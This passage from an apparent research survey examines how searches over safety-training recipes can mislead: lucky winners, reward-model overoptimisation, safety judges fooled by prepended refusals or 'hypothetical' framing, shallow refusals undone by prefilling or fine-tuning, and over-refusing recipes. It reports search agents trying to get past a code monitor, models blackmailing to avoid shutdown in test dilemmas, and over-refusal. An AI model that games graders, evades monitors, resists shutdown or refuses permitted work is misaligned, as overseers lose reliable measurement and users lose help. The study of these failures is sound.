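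A fresh re-test corrects for luck. The developer scores the winner again on items that the search has never used, and since the luck doesn't repeat, the expected score in the example drops back to 50%. If the recipes really differ, the winner keeps part of its lead. When true quality and test error both follow normal distributions, the share of the lead that is real is on average

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

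If the true pass rates have a standard deviation of 2 points and the test error is still 3.5 points, real differences between recipes account for 24% of the variance in measured scores. A recipe that scores 10 points above average is then probably only about 2.4 points better than average.

A re-test can also change which method looks best. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes a search for reward signals that help agents learn. The best candidate from the optimiser CMA-ES scored 0.707, and the best from random search scored 0.610. On fresh random seeds, all three CMA-ES finalists scored lower and all three random-search finalists scored higher, which left random search ahead by 0.632 to 0.596. Luck explains the lower scores but not the higher ones, so the new seeds may also have suited the random-search candidates better.

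### A grader with a blind spot

More testing doesn't correct a judge's consistent errors. Suppose attacks succeed against recipe A 20% of the time, and the judge catches all of A's harmful responses. Attacks succeed against recipe B 24% of the time, but B's harmful responses all open with "I can't help with that" before helping. If the judge misses a fifth of these, it measures B's attack success rate as about 19%, and the search keeps B. Testing both recipes on ten times as many attacks would only make the search more likely to pick the less safe recipe.

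In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the classic experiment on how such errors grow with optimisation. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used one large reward model as the "gold" standard. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences, then optimised GPT-3 models against these proxies. The proxy and gold scores rose together at first, but with more optimisation the gold score levelled off and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

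Write d for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. The gold score followed one curve when the team picked the best of n responses and another when they used RL:

$$R_{\text{best of }n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here α describes the early gains and β how quickly the proxy's errors offset them. (This β isn't the strength of a KL penalty.) The KL divergence for the best of n responses is log n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score is 0.90 for the best of 10 responses and 1.20 for the best of 150. It peaks at 1.25 around the best of 1,400 and falls to 1.16 at the best of 60,000.

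Larger proxies and more preference data reduced the problem. A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score the model could reach at a given distance from the original model, and worked much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that the KL result may depend on their settings.

They relate the curves to four forms of the Goodhart effect, from an earlier classification by Manheim and Garrabrant:

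- In the regressional form, the proxy equals the true value plus noise, so selection partly picks noise. The lucky winner among 150 recipes is an example.
- In the extremal form, optimisation pushes responses beyond the range that the grader learned from.
- In the causal form, the grader relies on a feature that accompanies quality without causing it. Apologies usually accompany refusals, so a model can please such a grader by apologising.
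- In the adversarial form, the model manipulates the grader deliberately.

In the simplest models of noise, the gold score would never fall as the proxy score rises, so the fall suggests another form was involved. The team attribute the fall mostly to the extremal form. They thought their models were too weak to show the adversarial form and warned that the curves might not hold for stronger models.

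Later work extends these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the RL curve also fits DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model to exploit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of preference data. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

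$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}$$

Once K passes log M, moving further from the original model brings no more true improvement and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. More data raises this limit only slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million allows about 41% more gain. The formula closely fitted the team's experimental results, but their gold standard was again a reward model, and their prompts covered general chat rather than safety.

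### How reliable are safety judges?

A search usually relies on a judge model or a safety classifier, and some of these are easy to mislead. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added a fixed sentence or two before or after each of 600 responses. They left the responses unchanged, so any change in the verdict was the judge's mistake. The table shows how often two of these additions changed a correct "unsafe" verdict to "safe".

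| Judge | Refusal, then "speaking purely hypothetically" | "For an accredited university course" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.9% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, stricter instructions | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 8.3% | 12.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Asking GPT-4o-mini three times and taking the majority verdict lowered its error only from 19.9% to 18.2%, so its errors were mostly consistent rather than random. Telling it to ignore tone and framing and grade only the harmful content worked far better. Developers should probably include this instruction anyway, but it may not fix errors that nobody has tested for. Zhou and colleagues wrote the additions by hand and didn't test the strongest judges available.

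Ordinary changes in style can also cause classifier errors. When *Know Thy Judge* (2025) used a language model to rewrite responses as stories, the share of harmful responses that three safety classifiers missed rose by 12 to 24 percentage points. Rewriting responses as bullet points made the classifiers slightly more accurate. A classifier could therefore score a recipe as safer than it is if the recipe makes the model answer in stories.

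Judges also differ in which kind of error they make more often. On the human-rights questions in *UDHRBench* (2026), a judge called Fanar, given no examples to follow, missed violations 14 to 20 times as often as it wrongly flagged acceptable responses. Another judge made more false alarms than misses. A search that used Fanar would tolerate harmful recipes, while the other judge might cause it to reject good ones.

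*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most pessimistic result. It compares four judges with 6,642 human labels, and on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did little better than chance. But people had labelled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already classified as harmful. This left out the clear refusals that make up most of an ordinary test, so the judges would do better in a typical search. The result is still worrying because much of a search involves scoring borderline responses.

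Stronger judges seem to agree much more. In *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the same 15,822 responses and found overall attack success rates of 53.6% and 50.0%. They ranked the tested models almost identically. Mahadik and colleagues also compared two judges' ratings of chat quality for models trained with different DPO settings. The judges' rankings correlated at 0.90 or more for models with at least 1.7 billion parameters, but at −0.27 for the smallest model, perhaps because its responses were too similar to tell apart. Judges may therefore be good enough to separate safe recipes from unsafe ones, but unreliable late in a search, when the leading recipes differ only slightly.

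### Choosing with a grader or training against it

A developer can use a grader to choose among finished models or put its score into the training reward. An Alignment Forum post, *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, explains the difference with a story. A man looking for a French speaker asks passers-by to translate a phrase, and the first person who can do it probably speaks French. Then he puts up a poster offering £1 million to the first person who can say the phrase. Now people look up the translation, so a correct answer is no longer evidence that they speak French.

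Using a grader to choose among finished models can select one that the grader wrongly scores highly only if training has already produced such a model by accident. RL against the grader can itself produce such a model, because it changes the model step by step towards whatever scores well, including behaviour that scores well only because of the grader's errors.

The post also considers the objection that good models may be too rare for selection to work. Suppose 1% of the candidates are aligned, and an aligned model is twice as likely to pass the test as a misaligned one. Then a model that passes has only a 2% chance of being aligned. If half of the candidates were aligned, the same test would raise the chance to 67%. Selection therefore needs either an accurate grader or a training method that often produces good models.

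Recipe search is riskier than choosing once from a fixed list, though probably less risky than thousands of RL steps against the same grader. The model may never train on the grader's score, but the agent that designs its training reads that score after every trial. After 150 trials, the agent may have learned what the grader scores highly, even without intending to exploit it.

Developers may still have reason to train with some good graders. A reply to the post, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that some measures are more useful in training and others when held back for testing. A developer with two good graders could train with one and test with the other, provided that they make different mistakes.

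### When the test repeats the mistake

Recipe B's harmful responses open with a refusal. If the developer re-tests the recipe on thousands of fresh attacks with the same judge, its attack success rate is again about 19%, which looks like a successful replication. Fresh attacks remove luck, but only a grader without the same blind spot can expose the judge's error.

Training a new grader on fresh data may not be enough either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) examines studies outside AI safety that use one statistical model to choose a policy and another, trained on separate data, to estimate its benefit. The estimated benefit can still be false, because two models of the same kind can make similar mistakes. The same could happen with two safety judges trained on different examples labelled under the same safety policy.

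Chen and colleagues avoided the most direct form of shared error in their ten main searches, because their agents didn't optimise the audit score. But the researcher and the code monitor were both Claude Opus 4.8, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 conducted and graded the audits. If Claude models overlook some kind of deception, the researcher might not train against it, the auditor might not provoke it and the judge might not notice it. There is no direct evidence that this happened. Repeating the audits with another company's model and some human grading would be a good check.

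### Search scores and audit scores

In the audits by Chen and colleagues, the winning recipe did little better than the median recipe, despite its higher search score. The two matched on deception, within a margin of error of about 0.6 points. On prompt injection, the median recipe improved results by 6.2 points and the winner by 6.6.

The search score was more useful near the bottom of the ranking. From the 1st to the 10th percentile, the audit score improved from 8.1 to 7.0 on deception and from 7.8 to 5.6 on prompt injection.

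Chen and colleagues present this as a question rather than a result, because they had only four recipes per failure and luck could produce the same pattern. If the recipes in the top half are about equally safe, noise largely decides their order. They may also differ mainly in how well they suit the benchmarks. In either case, a developer might do better to choose whichever high-scoring recipe least damages the model's other abilities, even if it doesn't have the top score.

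### Remedies and their limits

Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each miss 20% of harmful responses. If their errors are independent, a majority vote misses about 10%. A panel that flags a response whenever any judge flags it misses less than 1%, but it also raises more false alarms. If each judge wrongly flags 5% of safe responses, the panel wrongly flags about 14%.

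If all three judges miss the same responses, a majority vote still misses 20%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests that real judges are closer to this case. Three of the paper's judges were 51% to 59% accurate overall, but only 17% to 30% accurate on responses that all the other judges had graded wrongly. Independent judges would have stayed near their usual accuracy. On some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously on the wrong grade.

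A hidden test protects against lucky scores and against recipes that work only on the items used in the search. But its scores become biased if a developer also uses them to choose a recipe. If a developer scores five equally good finalists on 200 independent hidden items each and reports the best score, that score will be about 4 points too high. To reveal a blind spot in the search's grader, the hidden test also needs a different grader.

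*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to choose and test with the same pool of fresh items. The method, SIREN, freezes the shortlist and repeatedly splits the pool in two. One part sets a weight for each candidate, and the other scores the weighted combination, so the choice and the score use different items within each split. However, the weights in the main experiments only slightly favor higher-scoring candidates. A candidate that scores 10 points higher than another gets only about 1.1 times the weight, so the final figure is closer to an average of the shortlist than to the score of the one model a developer would release.

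Human labels are the most direct way to find a judge's blind spots, but only if people read responses that the judge passed. Checking only the flagged responses reveals false alarms but no misses. With recipe B, the judge passes about 808 of 1,000 responses, and 48 of those are harmful. Someone who reads 100 of the passed responses would expect to find about six harmful ones, compared with none for recipe A. A sample of that size is enough to reveal the blind spot, but not to measure it precisely.

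The developer has to repeat this for each finalist, because the judge's error rate depends on the response style that each recipe produces. Reading responses from all 150 recipes would be expensive. People make mistakes too, and Gao and colleagues point out that human labellers may choose responses that only appear to match what they want.

Running the test less often is easy, and it reduces both the effect of luck on the scores and the agents' chances to learn patterns in the grader's scoring. A team could run most of the search on ordinary benchmarks and save the best audit for three finalists. Choosing the best of three equally good recipes on 200 independent items overstates its score by about 3 points, compared with 9 for the best of 150. With this approach, though, the agents get no feedback from the best measure of safety, so they may spend days improving a benchmark score that no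 longer reflects safety. An occasional audit during the search would catch this, but each audit that changes the direction of the search makes the final one less independent.

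## Why do fixed refusal tests select shallow safety?

A search can pick the wrong recipe even if the grader never makes a mistake. Suppose a developer scores every recipe on the same 300 harmful requests and counts the refusals. One model refuses because it recognises that a request would cause harm. Another refuses whenever a request has a familiar cue, such as the word "bomb" or a well-known role-play opening. If all 300 requests contain such cues, both models get a perfect score. They differ only on other kinds of request:

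| Request | Model that recognises harm | Model that reacts to cues |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with a familiar cue | Refuses | Refuses |
| Harmful, without one | Refuses | Complies |
| Harmless, with a familiar cue | Answers | Refuses |
| Harmless, without one | Answers | Answers |

A fixed list of harmful prompts mostly covers the first row. More prompts of the same kind make the measurement more precise, but the two models still get the same score. The model that reacts to cues has shallow safety, which means its safe behaviour depends on surface features of the request or on the first words of the response, and fails when these change.

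A search will usually find the shallow recipe first if it is easier to produce. For example, if 20% of the recipes in a search space produce a model that reacts to cues, 2% produce one that recognises harm, and both kinds score 95% on the test, then the first recipe to reach 95% has a 10 in 11 chance of being shallow. Agents that read the leaderboard will then refine that recipe, and will see no reason in the scores to look for the other kind. Short training runs may make this worse, because a good recipe could look mediocre after 30 minutes if recognising harm takes longer to learn.

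### Safety in the first few words

The best-known example comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave 330 harmful requests to base models, which had no safety training, and forced each response to start with a refusal phrase. The table shows how often the responses were harmful.

| Model and forced opening | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 7B |
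|---|---|---|
| Base model, no forced opening | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| Base model, "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| Base model, "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Safety-trained model, no forced opening | 0% | 2.1% |

Pretraining data contains many refusals, so a base model tends to finish a refusal once it has started. When given the first five words of a refusal, the base version of Gemma did about as well as the safety-trained version. A recipe could therefore get an almost perfect score on this list by teaching a model only how to begin a refusal.

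Safety training seems to have mainly taught the models that Qi and colleagues tested to begin with a refusal. Llama 2 Chat started 96.1% of its responses to their harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The team then fed harmful answers to the base and safety-trained versions of the models and compared their predictions for each next token. The predictions differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that. When the team started the safety-trained models' responses with the opening of a harmful answer, the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens. Attackers can get the same result by optimising a string of characters that makes the model begin with "Sure, here is", or by sampling many responses until one skips the refusal.

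Ordinary training methods cause shallow safety. People who write example refusals don't start with half a harmful answer and then change course, so SFT data rarely show a model how to recover from a harmful opening. In RL, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so the reward rarely penalises what would follow one.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves a related result for SFT and DPO. Once a response is well under way, a base model already predicts the rest fairly well, which leaves training little to correct. For example, suppose a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 2% and a word in the middle 95%. SFT raises the raw score of each correct word in proportion to one minus its probability, so the increase is proportional to 0.98 for the first word and 0.05 for the middle one. The first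 update barely changes predictions later in the response, so the next updates to those predictions are small too.

Safety training that changes only the opening of a response is also easy to undo. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 Chat on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates, and the first few tokens changed most. Not all safety training is this fragile. Plaut trained agents to use tools more safely and then trained them for helpfulness, and 84% of the safety gain survived. But his second stage used no harmful examples, and the agents often acted safely by gathering information rather than refusing.

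### Deeper safety since 2024

To make safety training less shallow, Qi and colleagues added training examples that begin with a harmful answer and turn into a refusal, which made the model more resistant to several attacks. Later methods go further. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how much less likely safety training makes each token of an unsafe response. Averaged over positions 20 to 100, the natural logarithm of this reduction was 3.3 with the baseline training and 9.0 with a staged curriculum. A typical unsafe token therefore became about 27 times less likely with the baseline and 8,100 times less likely with the curriculum. Shallowness is a matter of degree, since even the baseline made these tokens much less likely.

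A model may also recognise harm without acting on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found a clear signal of harm in models' activations, even deep into a harmful response. The signal appears when researchers insert the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn, and is much weaker in the tokens the model generates itself.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess a request and commit to a decision before it replies. Training then changes the whole assessment instead of a few opening tokens. However, overwriting the decision still made replies safer or less safe, so an attacker who can write part of the response could target the decision. *ShallowDefend* also describes current models as shallow, but it cites Qi and colleagues, who measured Llama 2 and Gemma. Those results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

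A search that scores only ordinary responses to harmful requests does not favor recipes that produce this extra depth, because shallow and deep models both refuse.

### Searches with a single benchmark

Chen and colleagues tested what happens when agents have only one benchmark to improve. One team worked on prompt injection and saw scores only for Open Prompt Injection. Its winning recipe closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed −11.9% and 2.0%, making the model worse on the first and barely changing it on the second.

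The main search, which scored recipes on all three benchmarks, found a more general recipe. Its winner closed 79% of the headroom, measured by the geometric mean. The single-benchmark winner would have scored zero on that measure because it had a negative result. These are individual runs, but the gap is very large.

The jailbreak experiment was larger, with three teams of eight agents working on Phi-4-mini, each team using a different benchmark. In total, the teams proposed 1,188 methods and trained and scored 453 of them. The results are for the median agent's best recipe.

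| Benchmark the team could see | Headroom closed on it |
|---|---|
| HarmBench | 69.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 24.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 79.2% |

Chen and colleagues then tested each team's winner on three measures the team had never seen: the other two jailbreak benchmarks and the share of JailbreakBench's harmless prompts that the model answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average change was within 0.03 of zero for all three teams.

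That average could hide some progress, because a model that refuses more does better on attacks and worse on harmless prompts. But one of the three measures rose and the other two fell, so at least one of the two unseen jailbreak benchmarks got worse. A model that had become better at recognising harmful requests should have improved on both.

Agents can also exploit a test's format on purpose. In ten of the methods that Chen and colleagues flagged as cheating, the agent copied a benchmark's format in its training data and tried to get past the code monitor. None of the ten reached the top three on a leaderboard.

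### Refusing more is the cheap route

The simplest cue for refusal that a model can learn is that the user has asked for something. A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on a list of harmful requests. Zbib and colleagues' refusal-only runs showed that a few dozen training steps can produce a model that refuses almost every request.

The jailbreak teams found this route too. The over-refusal gate rejected their most extreme recipes, which would otherwise have dominated two of the three searches:

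| Benchmark | Headroom closed by accepted recipes | By recipes the gate rejected |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 28.6% | 80.1% |
| StrongREJECT | 43.1% | 95.2% |

The gate required a model to answer at least 58% of harmless requests, and one rejected model answered only 6%. Without the gate, the agents would have had a strong incentive to refine recipes like that one.

Refusal was also the cheap route in the week-long joint searches, although these used an open-ended audit instead of a fixed list. On GLM-4-32B, 69 of the 73 rejected recipes failed the over-refusal gate, 63 of them on that alone. The highest-scoring rejected recipe reached 48.02, compared with 21.61 for the winner, and every recipe that scored between the two also failed for over-refusal. Here is how much of the headroom each closed on some of the ten dimensions:

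| Type of harm | Winner | Best rejected recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment or hate | 32.5% | 88.3% |
| Sycophancy or delusion | 16.7% | 64.5% |
| Self-harm | 13.3% | 57.8% |
| Deception | 22.9% | 48.6% |
| Help with harmful tasks | 9.4% | 43.2% |
| Child safety | 37.8% | 30.9% |
| Misinformation | 11.8% | 17.8% |

Over-refusal could explain some of the large gains on sycophancy and deception, even though neither is mainly a matter of refusing. A model that won't engage with a user has little chance to flatter or deceive them. Some of the gain may still be real, because the rejected model was far from refusing everything. Its over-refusal rating was 1.87 on a scale from 1 to 10, though that was well above the limit of 1.02. The scores don't show how much of its safety would remain if it answered more harmless requests.

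On Qwen2.5-72B, over-refusal contributed to 84 of 90 rejections, including all 12 recipes that outscored the winner. The four highest scorers had also lost some ability at school maths. But one of the 12, which scored 42.81 against the winner's 38.66, failed only on over-refusal, with a rating of 1.034 compared with the winner's 1.015. The confidence intervals of the two ratings overlap, so the gate may have rejected a better recipe by chance. A strict gate stops recipes from winning by over-refusing, but it requires precise measurements when a recipe is near the limit.

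### Training on cases like the test

A search agent that knows what a test looks like will be tempted to train on similar cases. Anthropic's own safety team tried this by hand, as Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe. Their test put Claude in fictional dilemmas as an autonomous agent. It could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotage a competitor's research or frame somebody for a crime. The team fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, on several datasets:

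| Training data | Tokens | Harmful actions on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, ordinary safe responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, responses that reason about ethics | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, but more of it | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

A search that scored recipes only on the dilemmas would have rated the datasets in the last two rows about the same. But the team reports that training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The advice data, in which the model never has to act, gave the best overall result in those audits with a twenty-eighth of the tokens.

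Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic trained on similar dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, though the two models also differ in other ways. Kutasov and colleagues also point out that training on the kind of case a test uses makes the test less able to reveal remaining misalignment. They still consider direct training sensible for narrow problems, such as one specific jailbreak.

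Data unlike the test are not always better, because the quality of the reasoning in the responses seems to matter at least as much as the choice of situation. To make the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave. Without this step, the rate of harmful actions was 19%, no better than the 15% from training on ordinary responses to dilemmas similar to the test.

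The same study found another example of shallow safety. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests its safe behaviour partly depended on the name. The team reasoned that the model was falling back on stories about AI from its pretraining, so they trained it on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories in which AIs behave well. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the improvement from constitution documents also lasted through later RL.

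Other evidence on this kind of document training is mixed. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different sets of values, then gave both the same alignment fine-tuning. The models adopted different values, so the same fine-tuning examples can have different effects depending on what a model learned before. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early negative results. Documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse in closely related situations, but the effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. In realistic chat and agent tests, it made little difference whether the documents portrayed aligned or misaligned AI. The two studies used different models, documents and later training, any of which might explain the disagreement.

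Anthropic hasn't solved the problem either. In December, seven months after Kutasov and colleagues reported their successes, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement rather than a measured rate, but it comes from a team that investigates the company's own models.

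### Several tests at once

The remedy with the best evidence is to score every recipe on several different tests. All ten of Chen and colleagues' main searches did this, and each search's top recipe beat the untrained model on a held-out test. The jailbreak searches allow a fairly close comparison between using several tests and using one. When the agents had to improve Phi-4-mini against an adversarial suffix, a role-play persona and a reworded request all at once, the gain carried over to StrongREJECT, which the agents had never seen. When they worked on the same model with only one benchmark, the average gain on other tests was nearly zero.

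The tests have to contain different cues. A shallow recipe with a 30% chance of passing any one test would pass three tests with unrelated cues only 2.7% of the time, but it would still pass all three 30% of the time if they shared the same cue.

Testing on several benchmarks doesn't guarantee general safety. The winning deception recipe improved much less in open-ended audits than on its benchmarks. Running several benchmarks also takes time. Covering ten failures with three to five benchmarks each would have required 30 to 50 evaluations of every trained model, so Chen and colleagues switched to a single audit for their joint searches.

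### Harmless lookalikes and adaptive attacks

Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones expose a model that refuses in response to familiar cues. Results on these prompts should count in the score or in a gate, because an instruction to the judge isn't enough. In the jailbreak audit, for example, the judge is told not to reward refusals of harmless requests, but every request has a harmful aim, so a model that refused everything would still do very well.

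Lookalike prompts don't test whether a model complies with harmful requests that lack a familiar cue. A recipe could pass by training the model to refuse a short list of known attacks and answer everything else. Finding this weakness requires attacks that change, as in a multi-turn adaptive test, where the attacker rewords the request or approaches it gradually until the model stops recognising it. For example, ReSI's models resisted attacks like those in their training much better than they resisted X-Teaming, which they weren't trained on.

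Adaptive tests need to be paired with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, because a model that refuses everything defeats any attacker. MOSAIC's random mixture cut X-Teaming's success rate to 1%, but the model refused over a third of the harmless prompts on one test.

Prefilling can test whether a model's safety depends on the opening words of its response. The developer starts the response with the first few tokens of a harmful answer and checks whether the model recovers. This takes less compute than tests that need an attacker model or a long conversation, so a search could run it after every trial. If the search always used the same openings, though, it could select a recipe that trains the model to recover only from those.

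### Renewing the tests

A search can optimize for any fixed set of prompts, including lookalikes and prefilled openings. Renewing the tests each round makes it harder for a recipe to score well by fitting the model to particular prompts. ReSI partly does this by generating new attacks each round, but it always uses the same three methods, so the wording changes more than the kind of attack.

Chen and colleagues' audits vary more than fixed tests because the auditor model generates its own scenarios. But the variety still depends on what that one model can generate, and new scenarios don't correct errors in the grader.

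Renewing the attacks also makes scores harder to compare. If attack success falls from 40% in one round to 30% in the next, the recipe may have improved or the new attacks may be weaker. Running the previous round's winning recipe on the new attacks distinguishes these explanations, but requires one extra evaluation per round.

A developer can also include tasks where refusing is unsafe. In one of Plaut's test tasks, a user reports a fire and asks the agent to find and send the right firefighting unit. Refusing could be among the least safe responses, and so could sending a unit without following emergency procedures. Such tasks prevent a recipe from scoring well just by making the model refuse everything, but none of the models that Plaut trained on them clearly became both safer and more helpful.

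## How much testing does a credible safety result need?

Suppose a developer runs 500 fresh, varied attacks on a finished model, and a perfect grader finds that none succeeds. The model could still fail on 1 in 200 such attacks, because a model with that failure rate would withstand all 500 about 8% of the time.

The number of trials a developer needs depends on the claim. A few dozen trials can show that a recipe stops a common failure. Showing that a failure is rare, or that one good recipe is slightly safer than another, takes thousands.

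### Rare failures

If a model fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

This is the "rule of three". Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the exact requirements:

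| Claim, at 95% confidence | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| Fails less than 1 time in 100 | 299 |
| Fails less than 1 time in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Fails less than 1 time in 10,000 | 29,956 |

A single failure raises the last figure to about 47,000.

Published tests are often much smaller than this. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study that ran a version of OpenAI's o4-mini 2,800 times and found no cases of one kind of misbehaviour. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 930. Even 1 in 10,000 may be too high for a severe harm, since it would mean 100,000 failures a day at a billion messages a day.

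A recipe search needs even more trials, because the more recipes it tests, the more likely it is that one will pass by luck. If 150 recipes each fail once in 1,000 trials on average and each gets 3,000 trials, seven or eight of them will probably show no failures. To keep the chance of even one such false pass at 5%, the developer would have to run about 8,000 trials on every recipe. Choosing the winner first and then running 3,000 fresh trials on it alone takes far less work.

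The rule of three also assumes that the developer fixed the number of trials in advance. A developer who checks the results after every batch and stops once they look good has many chances to stop at a lucky moment. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound that remains valid however often the developer checks.

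They bound the chance that the next session reveals a new kind of failure. The classic Good–Turing estimate of that chance is the number of failure types seen exactly once divided by the number of sessions. If six types have each appeared once in 2,000 sessions, the estimate is 0.3%. This number helps developers decide when to stop testing, since they can fix or plan for the failures already found.

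### Comparing two recipes

To tell two failure rates p₁ and p₂ apart, a developer needs roughly this many trials of each recipe:

$$n\approx(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at the usual 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test detects a real difference of this size four times out of five. In each row of the table, the second recipe halves the failure rate.

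| Failure rates | Trials per recipe |
|---|---|
| 40% and 20% | about 80 |
| 10% and 5% | about 430 |
| 2% and 1% | about 2,300 |
| 1% and 0.5% | about 4,700 |

As recipes become safer, detecting the same proportional improvement takes more trials. Standard benchmarks are too small to reliably detect the improvement in the last row, a fall from 1% to 0.5%. In Kaur's simulations, AdvBench, with 520 prompts, would detect it only 23% of the time, and HarmBench, with 400, only 19%.

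These figures assume that every prompt is independent, but benchmarks often contain many prompts written from one template, and a model tends to pass or fail them together. With m prompts per template and a correlation of ρ between their results, the usual correction is to divide the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 520 prompts in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, that leaves the equivalent of about 150 independent prompts.

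Sampling several responses to each prompt reduces the effect of randomness in any single response. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared verdicts on Llama 3.1 8B with the majority verdict over 20 responses per prompt. The verdict on a single response matched that majority verdict 92.5% of the time, and the majority of three responses matched it 95% of the time. Three responses are a reasonable minimum for judging one prompt, but they don't count as three independent trials.

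### What a capability gate can miss

The gate that Chen and colleagues used in their ten main searches let through real losses of ability because it failed a recipe only when the 95% confidence intervals for the original and trained models didn't overlap. Their instruction-following test has 200 prompts. If the original model gets 70% of them right, each interval extends about 6 points either way, so the measured drop must be about 13 points or more for a recipe to fail. A recipe with a true loss of 10 points would fail no more than about a quarter of the time.

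Chen and colleagues estimate that the smallest drop the gate can detect is roughly 11 to 13 points, depending on the test, and say that it rules out a collapse rather than showing that ability is unchanged. All ten winners got worse at following instructions, though each loss was small enough to be chance. If gains and losses were equally likely and the results were independent, all ten would get worse once in 1,024 attempts. The real odds are less extreme because the ten winners started from only five models and so shared some baseline scores. Chance is still a poor explanation, especially since knowledge scores held steady or rose for eight of the ten.

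More prompts would help, but detecting a drop from 70% to 67% in this way takes about 3,800 prompts per model. It is better to compare the models prompt by prompt, which requires no extra testing and removes the noise that comes from some prompts being harder than others. Suppose the trained model fails 24 prompts that the original passed and passes 8 that the original failed. Its score has dropped by 8 points, and it would still pass the gate. But if training had made no real difference, the 32 changed results should split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 24 to 8 would happen less than 1% of the time.

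A strict gate with few prompts has the opposite problem, because it can reject a good recipe by chance. ReSI allows a loss of three points on 50 prompts. Suppose a model scored 48 out of 50 before training, and training leaves its true success rate at 96%. It needs 47 to pass, and if the new errors are independent of the old ones, it will fail about 14% of the time. Over a long search, a gate like this could discard quite a few good recipes.

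### What 186,000 conversations can establish

In the week-long joint search on GLM-4-32B, the evaluator held 548 audit conversations with each of 340 checkpoints, or about 186,000 in total. The search's twelve agents had eight GPUs each for seven days, or about 16,000 GPU-hours if all the GPUs were in use. MOSAIC completed five rounds of training and testing in 2.2 hours on four GPUs, or about 9 GPU-hours.

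The larger search used about 1,800 times as much compute but didn't test any one checkpoint for rare failures. If all 548 conversations with a checkpoint were clean, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 1 in 180, compared with about 1 in 62,000 if all 186,000 conversations had gone to that checkpoint and been clean. Either bound would apply to the auditor's adversarial scenarios, not to ordinary use.

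An audit of that size is much better at measuring averages. The winner's mean over-refusal rating was 1.047 on a 1-to-10 scale (95% interval 1.024 to 1.071). That is precise enough to rank most of the checkpoints, which a search has to do.

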